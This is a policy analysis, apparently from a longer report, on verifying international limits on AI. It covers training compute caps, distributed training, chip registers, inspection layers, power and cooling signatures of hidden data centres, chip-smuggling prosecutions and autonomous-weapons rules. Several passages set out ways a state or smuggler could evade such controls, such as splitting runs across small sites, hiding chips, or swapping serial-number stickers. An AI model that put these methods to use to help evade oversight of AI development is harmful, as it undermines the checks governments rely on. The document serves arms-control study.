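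People often confuse the falling price of running a model with the falling amount of computing needed to train one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and other estimates range from 9 to 900. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and companies compete, neither of which helps a developer stay under a cap on operations. After removing those effects, *The Price of Progress* estimated that better methods cut the price by a factor of about 3 a year. The newest survey of the evidence, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), puts that factor at 3.2 and notes that it is close to the rate for training.

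A cap might itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better methods may have made training only 20 times more efficient, compared with thousands of times at the largest scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that efficiency would have appeared to grow much more slowly if developers had not kept using more compute.

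This is encouraging for a cap, but Ho points out that the researchers tested runs of no more than 10¹⁸ operations and then extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. He also thinks much of the progress came from better data. One way to get such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so today's most powerful models could help train smaller ones that stay under the cap.

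Negotiators could lower the cap regularly to keep its effect constant. If g is 3, a cap that began at 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² after about four years. It would then affect many more laboratories and much smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these small groups to be the hardest to find.

The other remedy is to restrict research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose. Barnett thinks some restriction would be necessary if a halt were to last more than a few months. The need to restrict research is probably the weakest part of the case for limiting chips. Governments would choose chips because outsiders can count chips but not ideas, yet the limit would hold only if governments could also stop people from having and sharing certain ideas. Barnett suggests tracking and interviewing the few researchers able to make such advances, but that would help much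 less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Training across many sites

Developers used to train a large model in one data centre because its chips had to exchange corrections after every small step. Over home internet connections, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates, training a leading Chinese model in that way would take 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023, greatly reduces the traffic:

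1. Each site receives its own copy of the model and a different share of the data.
2. It trains that copy alone for up to 500 steps.
3. The sites then combine their changes into one updated model.
4. Each site takes the new version and starts again.

Training across several sites produces a slightly worse model than ordinary training, and the gap grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight worsens the model about as much as losing a third of the compute.

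Google has since removed the need for the sites to keep pace with one another, so that training can cope with hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports models about as good as those from ordinary training. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, one tightly linked cluster did useful work 40 per cent of the time, while 16 loosely linked groups did so 86 per cent of the time. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to develop methods that would also help a state get around a limit on sites.

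Large companies already openly spread computing work across multiple sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of data centres working on a single job, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. If a treaty capped only each site's capacity, a company could comply by building more sites, as navies did with cruisers. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips instead of data centres.

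Even a very low limit on each group of chips may not be enough. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, modelled a developer training over ordinary internet connections with groups of no more than 16 H100-equivalents, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Two such groups, costing $1.6 million in total, could exceed the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations within two years. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 groups and $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10²⁵. Rahman recommends also limiting the memory in each group, which restricts the size of the model it can hold.

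Volunteers pooling computers over the internet are a smaller problem for now. Epoch AI found that their largest training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. The compute used in these runs has been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models, but Epoch AI does not expect volunteers to catch up this decade. They could, however, reach a fixed cap without catching up. By the end of 2025, volunteers had trained models with up to 6 × 10²³ operations, not far below the level at which Scher and colleagues propose to ban training.

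### Compute used after training

A cap on training does not cover the compute used to run a model. This matters more now because newer models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer. A developer that cannot train a larger model may be able to make up some of the difference by letting a smaller one run longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a developer can cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute to train it. If the reverse also holds, a tenfold cut in training compute would be fairly easy to offset.

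Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Training and use are also becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from its best attempts, so a large part of training is running the model. In INTELLECT-2, a later volunteer project, the computers generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

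Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models because they do not consider them dangerous enough to stop, which makes the limit much easier to accept. But if anyone trained a model that was too dangerous to run freely, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips. Barnett considers this so difficult that it would be far easier never to train the model. A cap on training is therefore most useful before such a model exists, which is also when its benefits are hardest to prove.

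### Who would accept a limit

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million to China, or between 5 and 6 per cent. The share may be too low, because the data do not identify every owner and some smuggled chips may be missing. The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

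The choice of unit would therefore decide which country gained. A freeze on chips would preserve the American lead. If more than half of all AI chips are in American data centres, as Barnett's account implies, China would have to accept at most about 11 per cent of the American number. In 1922 Japan was reluctant to accept even 60 per cent of the American battleship tonnage. An equal cap on training runs would suit China better, because it would cancel much of the American advantage in chips.

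The United States would give up more than China under an equal cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would surrender the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The United States would still have many more chips than China for running permitted models, which might make the treaty easier for the United States to accept and harder for China.

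American leaders also gave up a likely lead in battleships in 1922, but battleships earned nothing, so stopping construction saved taxpayers money. AI chips earn money for their owners, and investors have paid for data centres because they expect better models. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the surplus from a deal would therefore have to come mostly from avoiding danger. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would easily justify the cost. A government that considers the danger remote, or expects to win the race safely, would see little reason to sign.

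In 2026, governments were far from agreeing to such a treaty. The European and Californian laws were in force but contained no ban, Britain tested models by agreement with their developers, and the American order requiring companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations had lapsed in January 2025. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that world leaders were unlikely to accept intrusive verification of AI at that time. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that China, which was still refusing to join nuclear limits, may not consider any arms control until it has caught up with the United States. If China takes the same view of AI, it will reject any ratio based on current chip stocks, though it might consider an equal cap.

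In 1922, each of the great naval powers could build its own ships. A limit on AI chips would depend more on other countries, because it would rely on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on chip-making machines from the Netherlands. Barnett recommends export controls to keep chip-making concentrated, but a country that cannot buy the machines has more reason to develop its own, and China already makes some AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years. Britain worried similarly about France and Italy when it negotiated the London treaty of 1930.

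## Checking a limit on AI chips and data centres

Governments that agreed to limit AI chips would have to track new chips so that none went missing, find the chips that already exist, and make sure that nobody used the known chips for banned work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the ideas concern the known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

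### From the factory to the data centre

Advanced AI chips are easiest to track where they are made, because fewer than 20 plants make them, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could count the chips leaving each plant and compare the total with the amount of memory that went into packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, for now, a plant for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly, and other countries could stop supplying machines to any plant that refused inspection.

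Sales records cover the next stage. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 3.4 million outside China belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres that house about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

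Scher and colleagues would replace these partial records with an official register. Under their draft treaty, each country would have to:

1. move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites within 120 days, and register the type, number, location and serial numbers of the chips
2. update the register at least every 90 days
3. give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch
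4. count broken chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction

Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Countries would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. Scher and colleagues take this idea from START I, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that nobody could confuse the missiles with space rockets.

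Inspectors could start with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest counting a random sample of the chips at each site and leaving cameras to show whether any are removed. Declared sites need a thorough search too, because a country could keep extra chips there. Baker lists three places to look: among the ordinary servers, in areas that supposedly hold no chips, and in secret rooms.

Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is, without entering the building, by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the key could make another computer answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that chips secure enough to resist a major government were at least two years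 away.

### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of checking what a country does with its chips into four claims:

- the country describes its large AI projects accurately
- those projects follow the rules
- the declared chips did no other large jobs
- the country has no large undeclared groups of chips

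They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle test all four claims.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of the code and data it used | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips | Needs development, and the strongest version needs new networking hardware |
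| Sensors | Meters record power use, and a trusted computer repeats parts of the declared work | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately and may earn a reward | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies and intercepted signals | Exists now |

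The sensor layer works much like nuclear accounting. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on particular data and hands over copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors pick a stretch of the training at random, repeat it from one saved copy, and check whether the result matches the next. They then compare the site's power use with the declared work to look for undeclared computing. If they can account for the work of a 100,000-chip site only to within 5 per cent, 5,000 chips could be doing undeclared work without anyone noticing.

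The chips' own security features would give inspectors the clearest view, but those features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security chip made by Intel. Makers usually can't repair such flaws after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The technology is still useful between organisations that have little reason to attack it. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute piloted it in confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

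If one layer fails, another may still detect the violation. The layers that rely on people also make the technical ones harder to defeat, because a state that wanted to plant a flaw in a chip would need help from designers and factory staff, any of whom might reveal it.

Suppose each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation. If the layers were fully independent, all six together would have a chance of:

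1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88 per cent

The layers are not fully independent, though. A state that used a small, closely watched team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying at the same time. If those three layers together were only as effective as one, the chance of detection would fall to 76 per cent. A country would also cheat on whichever of the four claims was hardest to check, so six good ways to examine declared chips would do little to reveal an undeclared site.

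Large AI projects have so far involved many possible witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues expect these numbers to fall as AI systems take over the engineering, though people will probably still build and maintain the data centres. Having fewer witnesses would be a serious weakness, because the checks that depend on people are the ones governments could use first.

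Baker and colleagues designed the six layers to check projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and colleagues want to control groups of more than 16 chips, and the power used by a group just over that size could easily fall within the margin of error of power meters. The layers would therefore suit a limit on the largest training runs much better than the strict limit in the draft treaty.

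### How much power a hidden site would need

AI chips use a lot of electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the site has to remove. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts by itself. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip once they add the rest of the servers and the network. The power a site needs is therefore:

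number of chips × 1.5 kilowatts

| H100 chips | Chips alone | Whole site | Ordinary users with similar demand | Does it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1.5 MW | A large hospital, hotel or cold store | No |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 15 MW | A paper mill or chemical plant | By its cooling, unless the owner disguises it |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 150 MW | A large cryptocurrency mine | Yes, though not with certainty |

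Other estimates are slightly lower. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, and Scher and Thiergart use 6 megawatts for 5,000. Newer chips draw more power. Teague and colleagues suggest that a site of the largest size might need 200 megawatts with Nvidia's H200 or B200, but it would also do more computation.

Power use alone seldom identifies an AI site. Data centres draw power at a nearly constant rate, unlike most offices and shops, which use much less at night. But smelters, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency sites, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. An inspector also needs the electricity company's records, which show nothing if the site generates its own power.

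Cooling is a better clue. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so seeing one would give a satellite analyst good reason to examine the building more closely. Smaller sites are harder to identify this way, because 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

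One test supports a dividing line at about 10 megawatts. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it comes from one small study of sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might still conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. However, intelligence agencies probably have better tools than Clymer did.

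The dividing line will also become less useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, in three years a site just below 10 megawatts could do the work of about 40,000 H100s. A satellite that can find every 10-megawatt building would then miss four times as much computing power as it does now.

### Whether to look for chips or buildings

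Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should mainly track chips, because they cannot count on finding a secret data centre. A state could split a training run among 20 sites of 5,000 chips instead of using one of 100,000. Each site would draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which a government could supply without attracting much notice. They add that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. Inspecting all of them would take a lot of work and would let foreign inspectors into buildings that run secret government networks.

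Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about satellites than Scher and Thiergart are, at least for undisguised sites with 10,000 or more chips. But Scher and Thiergart accept that a search for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. Scher's later draft treaty uses both methods, and he and his colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

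How small a site the agencies need to find depends on the cap. By the calculation of Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the most their draft would allow, in about two years. At the same speed per chip, larger groups would reach the strictest and loosest of the proposed caps in these times:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
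|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

A single hidden site that could break a cap of 10²⁷ would have to be so large that satellites would have a good chance of finding it. A container of chips in a car park would be enough to break a cap of 10²⁴, so governments would have to know where nearly every chip was. The stricter cap may be safer if everyone keeps to it, but it is far harder to check. The looser cap would also become harder to check as better training methods forced governments to lower it.

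Chip tracking also has a gap, because companies sold millions of chips before any register existed. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not match to a company, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use at small companies, but a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips go unwatched, whatever share of the total they make up. They are replying to some people's argument that old chips will soon matter little because factories produce so many new ones. Scher and colleagues are right if a fixed amount of computing is enough to train a dangerous model. The share would matter more to a country that only worried about falling behind its rivals.

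Tracking is therefore better for new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory, while searching for data centres is one of the few ways to find large groups of old chips. If tracking worked well from the day a treaty took effect, governments would have to search for hidden sites only once.

Teague and colleagues considered whether a state could hide a data centre on the seabed. Seawater would carry away the heat, so satellites would probably not notice the data centre once it was running. Building it would be much more visible, since only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables and perhaps half of them or fewer can lay a power cable of the necessary size. A secret data centre, like *Yamato*, may be easiest to notice while it is being built. Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 chips, failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days.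 Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide chips underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

### What smuggling has shown

The best evidence on tracking AI chips comes from American export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. American officials believe smugglers have still moved at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips there, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. That is less than 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, but about a tenth of the number that Epoch AI attributes to China and enough for one very large data centre.

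The prosecutions describe similar methods:

- In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through a front company called Janford Realtor, as Maruccia (2025) reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.
- In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who pleaded not guilty. Engadget reports that the company sold about $2.5 billion of servers to OBON, a firm in Bangkok, and that the servers allegedly went straight to China.
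- In September 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.
- In October 2026, American police arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. Prosecutors say he used false paperwork to send $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

One of Lui's orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips and came to about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. At that price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held the usual eight. A data centre with that many chips would be close to the smallest that satellites can reliably pick out. The arrest came about two years after most of the alleged shipments, which took place in 2023 and 2024.

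The OBON case shows how inspectors could have used power to check sales. Officials told Bloomberg that OBON would have needed 100 megawatts of data-centre space for all the servers it bought, and that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had far less. By the figures above, 100 megawatts would run between 50,000 and 67,000 chips. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a young company's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a "red flag", and that chips help such companies raise money for buildings. A treaty inspector would want to see the building before the chips left the factory, though Nvidia's answer is reasonable for a seller.

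The same case shows why checking paperwork or labels is not enough. The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off real servers and put them on dummies, which they showed to compliance officers. An inspector who switched on a random sample of the servers and checked the chips' identities electronically would have been much harder to fool.

Nvidia has argued that smuggled chips are of limited use because data centres are complex and it does not repair restricted products. Smuggling may raise costs, but Bloomberg found operators in western China building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted chips, which suggests that they did not expect the lack of repairs to stop them.

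American authorities have responded by tightening the rules. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to carry a way to verify their location. By December 2026, the Commerce Department had said that shipments of advanced chips to five more countries would need licences, with some exceptions, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Export rules can also miss chips that never leave the United States. A CBS News investigation found advanced chips at Chinese-owned companies there, and some of these companies had leased or resold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

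An embargo is a poor test of how an agreed limit would work, because one side imposes it on the other. China never promised to do without American chips, so Chinese companies that buy them aren't breaking a government promise, and China has no duty to search for the chips or admit inspectors. The United States can also change the rules by itself. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department revealed a smuggling investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, prosecutors had charged the four people in the Janford case with shipping the same chip.

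Under an agreed limit, China would have to register its chips and help to police them, and so would Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore if they joined. This should make private smuggling much harder. But a government that secretly broke the agreement would have far more money and protection than a private smuggler. Private traders would therefore probably be easier to stop than the smuggling record suggests, and governments harder.

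### What inspectors would learn

AI companies guard their models, training methods and data closely, because a rival that copied them could save years of work. Baker and colleagues suggest examining this material on a computer that both sides protect. The inspectors would supply the machine and make sure nobody had tampered with it, while the host would guard the room and control everything that left it. Ideally, only a "pass" or "fail" would leave the room, as with the information barrier for X-ray images.

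A fixed test of this kind reveals very little but may miss a clever violation. Human inspectors can follow up anything suspicious, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out inspections, since the host could erase their memory afterwards. Both sides would first have to agree that the AI inspector was honest and competent, which may be no easier than agreeing on a human one.

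The monitoring devices also create a risk, because a tap on the cables between chips could send secrets abroad or shut down the site in a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend that all countries use the same simple design, examine it together, and take apart a random sample of the devices. This would give the host the demonstrable control that Vaynman recommends, but it would take time, and covering every chip would require millions of devices.

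Scher and colleagues would ask for much more access. Anyone planning to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report all the code and training data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They could not take away data or storage devices, but a Chinese inspector could still learn how an American company trains its models, and an American inspector could learn the same about a Chinese company. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspection this close may reveal more than the inspected side can safely reveal.

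Counting chips would be easier to accept than monitoring what they do. Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns which chips less sensitive, though a list of data centres could still help an enemy choose targets. Armed forces would be the hardest case, because exempting their chips would give every government an obvious place to cheat, but including them would require foreign inspectors to visit the computers that analyse intelligence and plan operations. Keeping AI chips in separate buildings would limit what the inspectors saw, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

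### What would follow a breach

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, countries would first respond to violations with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chip-making machines from the start. One reason for gathering chips into declared sites is that other countries could more easily disable them there.

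Baker and colleagues list similar responses, ranging from committing the same violation in return to cyberattacks and military strikes, and hope that the threat of them would make using them unnecessary. They also consider a technical penalty, in which chips would need a regularly renewed electronic licence to run at full speed and an offender's licences would lapse. This would be quick and would hurt nobody physically. But a country would be taking a great risk if its rival could switch off its computers, so they suggest that several parties should have to approve any such step.

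Evidence of a breach would often be unclear, as it was with Japanese battleships in 1938. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond to it in stages:

1. ask for an explanation
2. investigate the particular site or project
3. demand closer inspection there
4. demand that the site stop work for a time
5. impose part of the penalty

They also suggest a way to tell whether a government is behind a company's violation. If the government must report violations on its territory and reports this one promptly, it probably was not involved. If foreign inspectors find the violation first, the government needs to explain why it did not report it.

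Timing would be harder than with battleships. If a country openly broke the treaty and could link a million of its declared chips, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days. A register that countries update every 90 days would give no warning, so inspectors would have to watch large sites constantly, and governments would have to decide on their response in advance. Scher and colleagues accept that breakout time might be short. They note that breakout might take a decade or more if everyone first dismantled the chips and their factories, but they prefer to let people keep using existing AI.

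The draft is weakest when the violator is one of the two leading powers. The United States and China would run the executive council, which would approve challenge inspections and take all its active decisions by consensus. If that rule covered inspections of their own sites, either could block one, which no single country can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sanctions might work against a small country, but the United States and China would have to rely mainly on the threat of resuming the race to keep each other in compliance.

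### Scoring AI chips for visibility

The five questions about observable production give very different answers for making chips and for using them.

| Question | Making new chips | Using chips that already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Easy: the plants are huge, though the chips are small | Mixed: satellites can find 10,000 chips in one place but not 1,000 |
| Duration | Easy: each chip passes through several known plants | Hard: a banned run may take hours or months, depending on the cap |
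| Sites | Easy: fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips | Hard: the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts |
| Inputs | Easy: the work needs rare machines and special memory | Mixed: large sites need unusual cooling, and small ones do not |
| Warning | Good: a country has to obtain chips before it can use them | Poor: a country that already has enough chips can start at once |

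Chip production is at least as easy to monitor as battleship construction was in the 1920s. The use of existing chips is harder to monitor, like the conversion of an aircraft factory, because the owner already has the equipment. A limit would therefore be easier to check if governments began registering new chips before they agreed on a cap, since they would later have to find every chip sold without a record.

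## Limiting autonomous weapons, whose software cannot be seen

An autonomous weapon may need nothing that an outsider would notice, whereas even a secret data centre needs thousands of chips and a large power supply. Once activated, the weapon selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The definition depends on what the weapon does, not how it looks, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

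### One drone, two programs

A small drone with a camera, a radio link and an explosive charge may need a pilot to pick out a vehicle on the video and steer the drone into it, or it may have software that picks out the vehicle from the same video. Both versions can come off the same production line, so an outsider who counted every drone leaving the factory wouldn't know how many could attack by themselves. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a rival may see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. Limits on AI chips would help little, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it.

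Even after an attack, public information does not always show how far a person was involved. In November 2026, experts said there was no evidence yet that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The same month, activists said armed forces had already used some in a few places, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

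### Why inspecting the code is not enough

If two countries agreed that a person must approve every strike, and let inspectors examine the software, the inspectors might find that a permitted drone has most of the software a banned one needs. A remotely piloted drone can have software that recognises vehicles, to help the pilot, and that follows a chosen target if the radio link fails. It may differ from a banned drone only in a setting that makes it wait for approval. Inspectors would also learn how the drone finds its targets, and therefore how to fool it. Lamberth and Scharre hope that future methods will verify what a program does without revealing how it works.

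Even a perfect inspection would be valid only until the next update, because a state could change the software after the inspectors left. In Coe and Vaynman's model, λ (the chance that cheating succeeds within one period) is close to 1 for a country that already has the drones and the software. If it equals 1, the chance of detection drops out of their inequality, and since an update costs almost nothing, what remains is:

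S ≥ W − V

The limit holds only if the surplus from the deal (S) is at least as large as the gain from cheating (W − V), and better inspections don't change this. Even this condition is optimistic, because the model assumes that a rival learns of successful cheating at once, while a secret software update might stay hidden until a war.

Lamberth and Scharre consider two remedies. One is to fit weapons with devices that alert inspectors to any change in the software. But if an army made a routine improvement on the eve of a conflict, its rival could mistake the alert for a sign of a violation. The other is to build the permitted program into the hardware, for example in memory that nobody can rewrite. A cheating state would then have to replace a part in every drone, which takes longer than downloading new software. But armies would also lose the ability to fix faults or adapt to new enemy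 tactics, so few are likely to accept this.

### Limits that do not depend on reading the software

| What the limit covers | What other states could check | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible features | Size, payload and numbers, at least for large weapons | Build just below the threshold, or arm civilian drones |
| Intended use | Manuals, training, sales material and captured weapons | Declare a different purpose |
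| Conduct | Encounters in peacetime and some attacks in war | Blame an accident, or say that a person chose the target |
| Nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Keep an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends |
| Records of attacks | Whether a record exists and has stayed unchanged | Make a false record at the time |

**Visible features** are the easiest to check. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments that fear swarms of small drones hunting people ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software guides them. Similarly, Cold War negotiators limited whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. But a ban on small armed drones would also cover the remotely piloted ones that armies already use, and it would be hard to enforce because a soldier can attach a grenade to a civilian drone. The approach is more promising for large machines. An uncrewed warship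 has to be built in a shipyard, so rivals could count such ships without knowing how much their software controls.

**Intended use** is the basis of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The ban sets no limit on a laser's power, so it does not depend on predicting how lasers will develop. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reports that many armed forces could build these weapons but none has fielded them.

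This is good evidence that a ban can hold without inspections. But armies give up little under this ban, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Armies would probably give up more under that ban. A manufacturer could also describe a weapon as anti-vehicle even if its software recognised people too.

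**Human control over nuclear launch** is the hardest of these limits to observe. The United States committed to it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably couldn't tell whether a country was keeping such a promise. Inspectors might see officers at their posts without learning whether those officers ever question the computer. Governments have their own reason to keep the promise, because a false alarm could start a war that would destroy them. That reason is weaker for a government that fears an enemy's first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond.

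**Records of attacks** would let investigators check afterwards who approved a strike and what that person saw. A state could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each record on the day of the attack. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The country under attack would know when and where many of the strikes happened, so it could ask for particular records and notice if one was missing.

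The fingerprint would not prove that the record was true when it was made. An operator might also have approved fifty targets in a minute without looking at them, though an accurate record would show how fast the approvals came. Records are therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious attack than for proving that a country has no autonomous weapons. Governments have shown limited interest in them. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the expert text of September 2026 lost its references to traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

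### Rules on conduct in peace and war

Rules on conduct work best when both sides can see the behaviour and neither loses much by complying. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. A navy could quickly change its ships' software, but other crews would notice the change in behaviour at the next encounter.

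Wartime rules have a much worse record. Before the First World War, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and provide for the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. German submarines mostly followed the rules at first. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on or ram submarines that pursued them. In February 1915 Germany declared a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning, and in 1917 it abandoned restraint altogether.

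The naval powers reaffirmed the old rules in 1930 and 1936. Germany followed them at the start of the Second World War but relaxed them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The submarine rules failed because they took away what made a submarine useful, and because the enemy's countermeasures made them dangerous to follow. Violations were easy to detect, since a sunk merchant ship was obvious. A rule that a person must approve every strike could fail in the same way. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator must either give up the attack or let the software finish it.

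When a rule allows a weapon only in some circumstances, states can argue about whether those circumstances apply. The 1907 Hague rule protected only "undefended" cities, and Germany justified bombing Warsaw in 1939 by saying that the city had defences. A 1980 protocol allowed landmines near towns if the army marked the minefield or the mines were close to a military target. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, many of them unmarked.

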